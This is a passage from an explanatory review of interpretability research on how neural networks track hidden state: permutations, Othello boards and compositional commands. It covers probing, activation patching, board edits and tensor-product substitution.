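For both three and five objects, some of the trained networks matched the tree pattern and others matched the parity-first pattern. Li and colleagues call these the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Some networks that differed only in the order of their training data learned different algorithms. No network matched the step-by-step or fixed-depth pattern. It isn't surprising that none learned the step-by-step algorithm at this length, because twelve layers are too few for one move per layer. The absence of the fixed-depth algorithm for three objects is more informative, because a transformer could have used it.

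Several other results support the distinction. In parity-first networks, patches that restored only part of the effect produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. In networks trained on three objects, a probe assigned the correct order a probability of about one third from about the second layer onward, as expected if only the parity is known. These networks also had attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) that focused on odd moves. In a parity-first network for three objects, one head gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3.3% for any head in the corresponding tree network.

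Li and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. A network that gathers information over doubling distances would produce the tree pattern in the patching test, whatever it did with the information. A stricter test would replace the combined effect of several moves, such as moves 5 to 8, with a different combined effect from another run, and check whether the final order changed as predicted. The patches covered whole prefixes, so they show how information travels more clearly than what each vector represents.

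### How the two algorithms generalise

Both kinds of network were accurate up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. The tree networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the order and for its parity. The two lengths were equal in the tree networks, but in the parity-first networks parity stayed accurate at longer lengths, so at some lengths these networks got the parity right but the order wrong. The calculation that follows parity is evidently the weak part of this algorithm, and the researchers suspect that this calculation relies on memorised cases.

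A smaller experiment increased the training length in stages, from 10 moves to 25, 50 and 100. All five networks mastered 25 moves. The two that learned the tree algorithm could then extend to 50, but the three that learned the parity-first algorithm could not. Five runs aren't many, but they agree with the main result and show a difference that testing at 25 moves would have missed.

If each layer of the tree networks doubled the span, twelve layers would cover 4,096 moves, and a lack of layers wouldn't explain why the networks fail soon after 100. Another possible reason is that each layer has its own weights. A layer that has learned to combine groups of 32 moves doesn't help a later layer combine groups of 128, and training on 100 moves never requires groups that large. A network can therefore learn a real algorithm for the lengths it has seen that doesn't work for longer ones.

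Which of the two algorithms a model learned depended much more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models learned each about equally often, while Pythia models tended to learn the tree algorithm if pretrained and the parity-first one if not. Training models to predict parity beforehand pushed them towards the parity-first algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the tree algorithm.

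### Recurrent networks with linear updates

A recurrent network reuses one update at every move, so a single layer can carry out the step-by-step program on a sequence of any length. State-space models, which include the S4 and Mamba networks from the counting experiments, can train in parallel because they use a linear update,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state after input $x_t$ and $A_t$ and $B_t$ are matrices. S4 uses the same $A$ at every step. Mamba lets $A$ depend on the input but keeps it diagonal, so each entry of the state is only multiplied by a number of its own.

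Merrill and colleagues proved that under either restriction, these models have much the same limit as transformers. If the common conjecture holds, no model with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through swap sequences of every length. The diagonal case is fairly intuitive, because diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order with the same result, whereas the final position of the cups depends on the order of the swaps.

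The experiments compared three tasks with 60 possible states each. One used the 60 even permutations of five objects, another used addition modulo 60, and the third used moves whose order matters but which can be broken down into counters. A single-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on every task except addition. A fixed-depth circuit can solve the third task, so the theoretical limit doesn't explain all of their difficulty. The researchers trained and tested the models separately at each length, so the results show how much depth each length requires but don't test length generalisation.

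Parity shows how a small change to the update, allowing a negative multiplier, can help. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0. For each 1 in the input, the network multiplies the state by −1 and adds 1, and for each 0 it leaves the state alone. During a run of ones, the state then alternates between 1 and 0, which is the parity. If the multiplier can't be negative, a long run of ones makes the state settle towards a limit or grow without end, and with finite precision the network eventually can't distinguish odd counts from even ones.

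In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended this argument to matrices. They proved that a linear recurrent network can't track parity at every length if its matrices have only positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along particular directions). They also trained a diagonal network on parity with sequences of up to 40 bits and tested it on sequences of up to 256. Its accuracy rose from chance to 100% when they let its multipliers range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

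For shuffled objects, the clearest example is DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network with the update matrix $A = I - \beta kk^\top$. Here $k$ is a vector of length 1, and the eigenvalue along $k$ is $1-\beta$. Suppose the state has one entry for each of three cups, and let $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$A_{\beta=1} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\beta=2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

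The original DeltaNet keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ it averages the first two cups and loses the difference between them. At $\beta = 2$ the eigenvalue along $k$ is −1, and the matrix swaps the two cups exactly. One layer can therefore track any sequence of swaps if each token describes a single swap. *DeltaProduct* (2025) notes that other reorderings need more layers. Allowing $\beta$ up to 2 doesn't seem to harm ordinary language modelling, since Grazzi and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that performed about as well as the originals.

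### Shuffled variables in code

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks can learn to track a shuffle by predicting text, without a label after every move. They wrote Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of them. The network gets useful feedback only when it predicts the printed values.

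Three networks of 280 million parameters (the original DeltaNet, DeltaNet with the wider range, and a transformer) were trained on 15,000 sessions with up to 64 commands and up to eight commands between prints. Only DeltaNet with the wider range reliably learned the task. In all five runs, it also generalised to 128 commands with 16 between prints, which the other two did not. A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, did better when the commands were simple swaps with frequent prints, but it rapidly lost track of the order as the prints became rarer.

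The successful network seems to track the order in a single head of its twelfth layer, which consistently set $\beta$ close to 2, the value that produces a swap. When Siems and colleagues restricted the range of $\beta$ separately in each head of that layer, accuracy fell substantially for this head and stayed the same for all the others. This is good evidence that the network depends on the head's negative eigenvalues. But because the edit disables a mechanism rather than inserting a chosen order, it can't show that the head stores the whole arrangement in a form that later layers read. One head could handle arbitrary reorderings even though each update makes only one swap, because each command covers several tokens and so allows several swaps.

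Real programs are harder to track because they don't always show which steps they take. A line might swap two variables only if a random number is below one half. The network then has to keep a probability for each possible order, and when a printed value rules out some orders, it has to scale up the rest to add to 1 again. A linear update can't do this scaling, but an ordinary recurrent network can rescale its state at each step. In one of the paper's examples, each cycle of a random swap and a print halves part of the remaining probability, which would reach zero in 32-bit arithmetic after about 150 cycles. The analysis covers two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so it doesn't prove that every linear network must fail.

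### Looking for the wrong program

The step-by-step program gives the right answers, so it would be a natural choice for an alignment test on a transformer. Suppose a network uses a perfect tree on 100 moves, and the experimenter looks for a variable that holds the order after move 50. A probe would find that order at position 50 after six layers, because the position's group then covers up to 64 moves. If the experimenter replaces it with a different order, the step-by-step program predicts a different answer after move 100.

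Replacing the order stored at position 50 won't change the answer, because position 100 never reads it. In the seventh layer, position 100 combines its own group, which covers moves 37 to 100, with the order stored at position 36. Interchange intervention accuracy for this variable would be close to zero, and a search over rotations at position 50 couldn't improve it, even though the network is right on every sequence of 100 moves. The same edit at position 36 would change the answer as predicted.

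A low score like this one rules out the step-by-step program, but it isn't evidence that the network relies on memorised cases or a loose approximation. The experimenter would also have to test other programs, including ones whose variables are compound moves. Li and colleagues could recognise the tree algorithm because they had worked out its predictions beforehand. They also identified the parity-first algorithm, although they knew of no earlier proposal to solve the task that way, so a list of candidates taken from the literature may leave out the program a network has learned.

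## Flipping squares on an internal game board

The order of five cups is a single variable with 120 values. The board game Othello has a much larger latent state of 64 squares, each of which can be empty, black or white. An experimenter can therefore try to change a network's representation of one square and leave the other 63 alone.

The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. A list of moves contains only the squares played, so finding the colour of a disc means working through all the flips.

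### A network trained only on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022; not the Li of the shuffling study) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in an Othello game from a list of the earlier moves. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares outside the centre, and the network received no rules or picture of the board. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the random-play network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

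To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%. The network had never seen the test sequences, although some of the same board positions could have come up in training through a different order of moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so its low error on the trained one must come mostly from what the network learned, rather than from the probe working out the board from the moves by itself.

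### Changing one square

The edit uses this probe to find new activations, so, unlike an interchange intervention, it doesn't need a source run. The edit has five steps.

1. Run the network on a partial game up to the fourth layer.
2. Choose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
3. Adjust the activations at the latest move until the probe reports the new board.
4. Compute the next layer from the edited activations, edit its output in the same way, and continue up to the eighth layer.
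5. Compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board.

The adjustment in the third step is gradient descent on the activations:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of it, $B'$ is the new board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between $p(x)$ and $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed.

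The edit has to be repeated in later layers because they can rebuild the original board from the move list. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the edit persisted only after further edits. Starting in the earliest layers worked less well because they don't yet represent the board reliably, and starting in the last layers left too little computation for the network to respond to the change.

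After a successful edit, the network should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. For example, suppose a game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, where letters are rows and numbers are columns. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black, and white can now play C4, C6 or E6. If the experimenter changes D5 back to white in the network's internal board, white's legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The network should then stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5.

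For a board with $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Every illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so each adds two errors to the count. This measure sets the number of predicted moves to the correct value in advance, but a second measure, which compared the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, showed a similar pattern.

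### Boards that no game can reach

The edited board in the example cannot occur in a legal game, so training on legal games could not have included it. After one move, every game has four black discs and one white disc, but this board has three black and two white.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits to boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 to boards that it can't. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Because errors come in pairs, at least about 940 of the reachable cases and 970 of the unreachable ones had no errors.

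This is strong evidence against a table of whole boards, which would have no entry for a board that can't occur in the game. It's also expected if the network can set each square separately, as a program can. The lower error on unreachable boards doesn't show that they are easier, because the two sets contain different positions. The paper defines the unreachable boards but doesn't explain how the researchers constructed them.

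Reachability may also matter less than it appears. Even when the new board is reachable, the moves in the input lead to a different board, so training never paired those moves with the new one. Both sets of edits may therefore produce off-distribution states.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) makes the comparison more carefully, using an exhaustive search to check whether any legal game ends on the edited board. On standard Othello, every editing method worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, which supports the earlier result. In a variant called adjacent-flip, the IM editing method worked on both kinds of board, but better on reachable ones.

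The edits failed in variants without flipping, so success on impossible boards in standard Othello doesn't carry over to every similar game. In these variants, changing one disc's colour always gives an impossible board, so single-disc edits can't be compared across reachable and unreachable boards. The researchers also changed two discs of opposite colours at once, which keeps the number of each colour the same. On unreachable boards, IM still moved the changed cells towards the target (a score of 0.65) but damaged the rest of the prediction (a fidelity score of 0.08). This is possibly because, without flips, a disc's colour depends only on who played it, so the network could read the colour from the move list without keeping a separate colour variable.

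### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. When the researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), linear probes on the same random-play network read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

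For an occupied square, let $s$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so the disc is black when $st = 1$ and white when $st = -1$. If the network stores $s$ and $t$ along two directions, a linear probe can read $s$ directly, but no weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

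When squares are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", the edit doesn't need gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for a square's new label to the activations at each layer. As with the earlier method, editing too few layers had little effect.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
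| Adding a direction, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Adding a direction, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Erasing a disc is arguably a stranger change than flipping one. Each move adds one disc to the four at the start, so the board must hold 20 after 16 moves. Erasing one leaves 19, which no game has at that point. Yet the network made even fewer errors after an erasure than after a flip.

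The board doesn't explain all of the network's predictions, however. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. This still happened when the researchers counted only the squares that make each move legal, instead of the whole board. Since edits to the board also worked in the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that it makes a simple guess early and refines it with the board later.

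Other researchers have since found similar representations in more networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy by what they call unsupervised grounding, and they consider this much stronger evidence that networks learn the board. Their results show that the finding isn't peculiar to one architecture, but the accuracy measures only how well the researchers could read the board.

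The usual probes learn a separate direction for each of the 192 pairings of a square with a state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead treats squares and colours as separate concepts that combine, much like Smolensky's roles and fillers, and finds structure that the directions share. This shared structure makes the representation closer to a set of typed variables than to a list of unrelated features.

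### A bag of local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, argues that the network combines many small rules for flipping discs, each tied to particular squares. A programmer would instead write one rule and apply it to every square and direction.

One such rule appears in the first two layers. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct the result. The report also shows the readings of many squares rising and falling from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up unreliable clues.

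The evidence is more systematic for the step from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if an unbroken line of opposing discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own discs. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, about 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers looked for neurons that are active when the board contains any of a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal. They found 610 neurons that matched their groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.99. Neurons of this kind in three of the layers covered 75.2% of all patterns.

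To test whether the network uses these neurons, the researchers disabled them. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%. The researchers think the last layer reduces high probabilities so that all legal moves end up about equally likely, as they are in random play. The neurons clearly influence their associated moves, but 1.5% is a small effect, and the network may have other ways to reach the same prediction.

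The report also couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the local rules. Several readers replied that a transformer may have to use something like these local rules, because the step-by-step program needs up to 60 updates and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A network that checks all the squares at once also needs separate machinery for each square, even if every copy does the same thing. One reader compared this to a circuit for adding numbers, whose parts look like unrelated logical operations although the whole circuit carries out an exact algorithm.

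On this reply, the test is whether a short description generates all the local rules. The 1,036 patterns have such a description, since they are the same rule repeated across the board. The rule about A4 fits that description less well because it omits a condition that Othello requires. The evidence for heuristics is therefore stronger for how the network calculates the board than for the pattern neurons, which could be a parallel version of the correct rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to automate the search for such neurons.

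### Different routes to the same board

If the board is all that matters, two lists of moves that reach the same board with the same player to move should have the same legal continuations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test that doesn't require looking inside the network.

They wanted a stricter test than whether the next move is legal, and they show why with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because the columns are hardly ever full.

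The researchers took two lists of Othello moves that led to the same board. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first list, then tested those continuations after the second. The network failed if it gave any move in them a probability of 1% or less. A second test used two different boards and checked whether the network accepted continuations that were legal on one but not the other.

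The two original networks scored very differently. The random-play network scored 0.98 on the same-board test, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00 on different boards. The championship network scored 0.00 on the same-board test, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27 on different boards. The random-play network, in which Nanda and colleagues edited the board, therefore also passes the behavioural test. The championship network fails it, even though a nonlinear probe can read about 90% of its squares.

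That failure may come partly from the championship network having learned to predict experts' moves. Experts avoid many legal moves, so the network should give those moves low probabilities. If it gives a poor move 1.2% after one opening and 0.8% after another, it fails the test even if its internal board is the same in both cases.

A further experiment is harder to explain this way. When the researchers had each network play out games but replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, the random-play network still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship network completed 5%. Random legal moves are out-of-range inputs for a network trained on expert play, and its ability to play legally evidently didn't extend to them. The championship network was also trained on far fewer games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

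Networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan show that varied data don't always fix the problem. One trained on random walks made almost no illegal turns, and a probe could read its location 99% of the time. It passed every case of the same-state test when the researchers looked one turn ahead, but only half when they looked further. The Othello edits were also checked only one move ahead, so they don't show whether an altered board would affect later moves.

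### Learning a new task from the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the same group (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on Othello would use the board when it learned something new. They assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to each board, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two move lists that reach the same board, and its answers for different boards should vary independently of each other across the sets.

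On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for agreement on the same board and 0.624 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training therefore gave no advantage on the first measure and worsened the second, although the trained network's top move was legal 99.9% of the time. Training did improve the first measure for the four recurrent and state-space designs tested.

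All the networks were more likely to give similar answers for two different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to predict the next move, and they see the 2024 report on heuristics as support for this.

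Random labels are a hard test for a network that represents squares separately. Two boards that differ in one square may have opposite labels, but the network's activations for them should be very similar. The network may therefore separate them poorly even if its internal board is accurate. The imperfect agreement is more troubling, because a network that learned the new task only through the board should treat two move sequences that reach the same board alike.

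The same work also found that Othello training helped a great deal when the new task depended on the board in a simpler way. After further training to say which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without Othello training. When the task was to say which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. The network evidently had information about the board that it could reuse, but the board wasn't the only thing that affected its output.

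*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that the bias towards boards with the same legal moves comes from the direct training signal for features that help predict the next move. It attributes the rest of the board representation to indirect effects. For example, a feature can be useful for predicting later moves, or it can come from a circuit that the network also uses for something else. On this account, a network can have a real board representation that is best developed where the next move depends on it.

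### The board and the rules that use it

The edits are good evidence that the random-play network has a board variable and uses it, at least to choose the next move, but much weaker evidence that the rules it applies to the board are general. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run out from its square, and 20 million random games probably contain every one of the 1,036 patterns many times. Flipping one disc usually replaces some of these patterns with others from the same list, so even an unreachable board can consist entirely of patterns seen in training. A network with a separate detector for each pattern would then pass the test on unreachable boards just as well as a network with one rule for all the patterns.

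To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to keep a pattern out of training. Suppose no training game contains a line of three opposing discs between the empty corner A1 and the player's disc at A5, though similar lines occur at the other corners. After training, the experimenter edits the board to create that line at A1. A written Othello program would allow the move to A1, because it applies the same rule at every corner. A network with separate detectors for each square might not, just as Marcus's network with one node per digit might not copy an untrained digit.

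## Commands and lists: replacing internal vectors with a symbolic formula

It is easier to keep one combination out of training, and leave similar ones in, when a network works with words instead of a game board. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, did this with SCAN, a small artificial language in which a network translates commands into actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, and "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. "Jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times, because the agent jumps at every step of a full turn. The words "and" and "after" join two commands. In all, 13 words make 20,910 commands, each with exactly one right answer. A programmer could translate them with a few rules like

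$$\text{translate}(x\ \text{twice}) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(x)$$

Here $x$ is a variable that can stand for "jump", "walk left" or any other phrase that "twice" can follow.

Lake and Baroni trained pairs of recurrent networks. In each pair, an encoder read a command word by word and condensed it into a vector, and a decoder turned that vector into a sequence of actions. They tried 180 designs, including simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

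| Split | Training | Test | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Answers of up to 22 actions | Answers of 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New primitive, "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and commands without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New primitive, "jump" | "Jump" alone, and commands without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

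The random split tests networks within the training distribution, and it is easier than it looks. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right, so it hadn't memorised whole commands. But even small training sets contained nearly all the phrases that "and" and "after" can join, so a network could do well by recombining large, familiar pieces.

On the length split, one LSTM succeeded mostly on the shortest of the new answers, and only when the command had eight or nine words. In training, answers of 20 or more actions had always come with commands that long. "Jump around left thrice" breaks this pattern because it has four words but needs 24 actions. Some failures came from stopping too early. When the researchers forced the decoder to continue to the right length, the best design's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it was still only 22.8% on answers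 of 48 actions.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is more revealing because the two actions appeared in different ranges of training examples. LTURN also occurs in answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the decoder was trained to produce it in many contexts, while JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". The 90.3% score on "turn left" therefore doesn't show that the network could apply its rules to any new value of $x$. Its errors suggest that it couldn't, since one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

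The encoder's vectors show part of the problem. Lake and Baroni compared them by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The vector for "run" had a cosine of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", while no vector had a cosine above 0.15 with "jump". The network evidently didn't represent "jump" as the same kind of word. Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A network that had learned the rule should reach nearly 100% once it represented "jump" as a verb like the others.

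The "jump" split may not be a fair test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided this problem by testing new combinations of words that already had varied uses in training. The networks generalised considerably better but still did not learn the rules, according to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). Architecture also matters, as *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) found when it compared transformer designs on twelve datasets. Some generalised to new combinations far better than earlier transformers had.

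### Training on many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer and changed the training instead. In their method, meta-learning for compositionality, every training episode uses a different small language with randomly generated rules. The network receives some worked examples and a new instruction in that language, and must produce the answer. Because the meanings change between episodes, it can't store them in its weights and has to work them out from the examples. The weights stay fixed after training.

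The researchers gave 25 people a test of this kind, with 14 examples and 10 new instructions in an invented language. People gave the answer the rules require 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when that answer was longer than any in the examples. The most systematic transformer scored 82.4% and 77.8% when it sampled answers from its probabilities. It made no errors when it always chose its most probable answer.

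For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between episodes. The error rate on the "jump" split fell below 1%, compared with almost 99% for the best of their earlier networks. But training now routinely includes words with new meanings, so "jump" is much less of an out-of-range input than it was in 2017. The benchmark tests also concentrated on new words and new combinations of words, not new sentence structures. However, the best network could infer some rules that had not appeared in any training episode, so it had learned more than how to fill in new words.

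The transformer also made errors like those people make, such as translating each word into exactly one symbol. The researchers had put such errors into the training answers at about the human rate, which makes the similarity less surprising.

The transformer's outputs don't show whether it follows rules internally. A symbolic program with the correct rules and human-like lapses predicted people's answers about as well as the transformer did. The log-likelihoods were −357.2 for the program and −358.1 for the transformer, where values closer to zero are better. The transformer did predict people better on a second task, in which they guessed meanings without any examples (−693.1, against −1,008.5 for the program).

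Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, identified the circuit that a small transformer uses to solve a compositional task. They checked the circuit by disabling parts of it and described how it works in a form close to a program. Using this description, they could edit the activations to steer the model's behaviour predictably.

### Encoding a list as a sum of products

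A circuit analysis follows the network's computation step by step. An alternative is to guess that the vectors the computation produces have a particular form, such as Smolensky's tensor products.

Take a list of two letters, and let each letter be a single number, with A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3. Give the first position the vector (1, 1) and the second position the vector (1, −1). To encode the list CA, multiply each letter by the vector for its position and add the results:

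$$3\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, -1) = (4, 2)$$

The list AC has the same letters as CA but a different code, (4, −2). Each coordinate depends on both letters, but the letters are easy to recover. For CA, half the sum of the coordinates is 3, so the first letter is C, and half their difference is 1, so the second is A. Subtracting 1(1, −1) and adding 2(1, −1) replaces the second letter, A, with B. This changes both coordinates, from (4, 2) to (5, 1), the code for CB.

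In practice, a letter is also a vector with many entries. The tensor product $f_i \otimes r_i$ of a letter's vector $f_i$ and its position's vector $r_i$ is a table containing every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. The whole formula is

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where the matrix $W$ and the shift $b$ turn the summed table into a vector $E$ of the same size as the network's own.

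### Replacing the encoder

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) introduced a way to test whether a network has learned such a code by itself. The experimenter trains a network normally, records the encoder's vector for each input, and chooses a set of possible roles, such as "first" and "second". They then fit the letter vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the recorded vectors. Finally, they remove the encoder and give the decoder the formula's output instead. If the answers are still correct, the formula's output contains what the decoder needs. The decoder isn't involved in the fitting, so it can't adapt to the formula's errors.

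*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), by Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, applied this method to a recurrent network that had mastered SCAN, and used a second network to learn the roles. The substitution succeeded, and they concluded that the encoder's representations were compositional. An experimenter could also try this on a network that fails the "jump" split, by building a vector for "jump twice" from its parts and giving it to the decoder. If the decoder produced JUMP JUMP, the fault would lie in the encoder.

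McCoy and colleagues have extended the method, which they call DISCOVER, to more kinds of network. They began with lists of one to six letters, which the networks had to copy, reverse or interleave. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. They used a feedforward network, a GRU, an ordinary transformer and a transformer whose decoder had access to only one of the encoder's vectors, so that vector had to hold the entire list.

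They compared five sets of roles. The table shows the role of M in the list QMZC.

| Roles | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Second | 6 |
| Position from the right | Third from the end | 6 |
| Position from both ends | Second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | Present | 1 |

With positions counted from both ends, the average accuracy after substitution was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3% in the other. For GRUs that reverse lists, the lowest score in ten runs was 99.98%. A formula that ignored order failed on all three tasks, as expected. It worked fairly well only when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

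### Sentences, arithmetic and code in language models

McCoy and colleagues tested seven open language models, using the vector at the full stop that ends a list or sentence. They trained a new decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from this vector, then gave the decoder the formula's version of the vector instead. On simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors with either vector.

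On more complex sentences, the decoder was more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real ones. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues think the formula is a cleaner version of a structure that the model implements imperfectly. That is plausible, but the formula also has an unfair advantage because it starts from the correct words and positions. If the model had lost an adjective altogether, the formula would put it back, which would also raise the decoder's score.

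Because the decoder was new, this experiment doesn't show that the language models use the structure themselves. The researchers therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, with six tasks:

- arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python functions
- making sentences passive
- changing past tense to present
- turning statements into questions

The researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors at all 25 layers for every part of the prompt that varied or came after a varying part, then let the model write the answer.

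The most successful formula treats each token's vector as a record of that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combines two places in the task, such as "the subject noun, as represented at the verb". With this formula, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's on every task. GPT-OSS scored 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks. Formulas in which each vector represents only its own token did worse on all six tasks, so the model's vectors evidently combine information from several tokens.

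### Editing one part

An edit subtracts the product for the old item and its role, then adds the product for the new one, as in the two-letter example. Unlike DAS, DISCOVER never uses the result of an edit during fitting, so a successful edit confirms a prediction. Edits to the list networks succeeded almost every time. The researchers left out the ordinary transformers because each of their vectors represents only one letter, so an edit would have replaced the whole vector.

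These are some of the edits they made to GPT-OSS, with 100 trials of each type.

| Task | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace a number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Code | Replace a letter in a list | 99% |
| Code | Change how often a list repeats | 100% |
| Code | Call the other function | 95% |
| Code | Use the other list as input | 96% |
| Code | Move a letter to the other list | 95.0% |
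| Present tense | Move an adjective | 98.0% |
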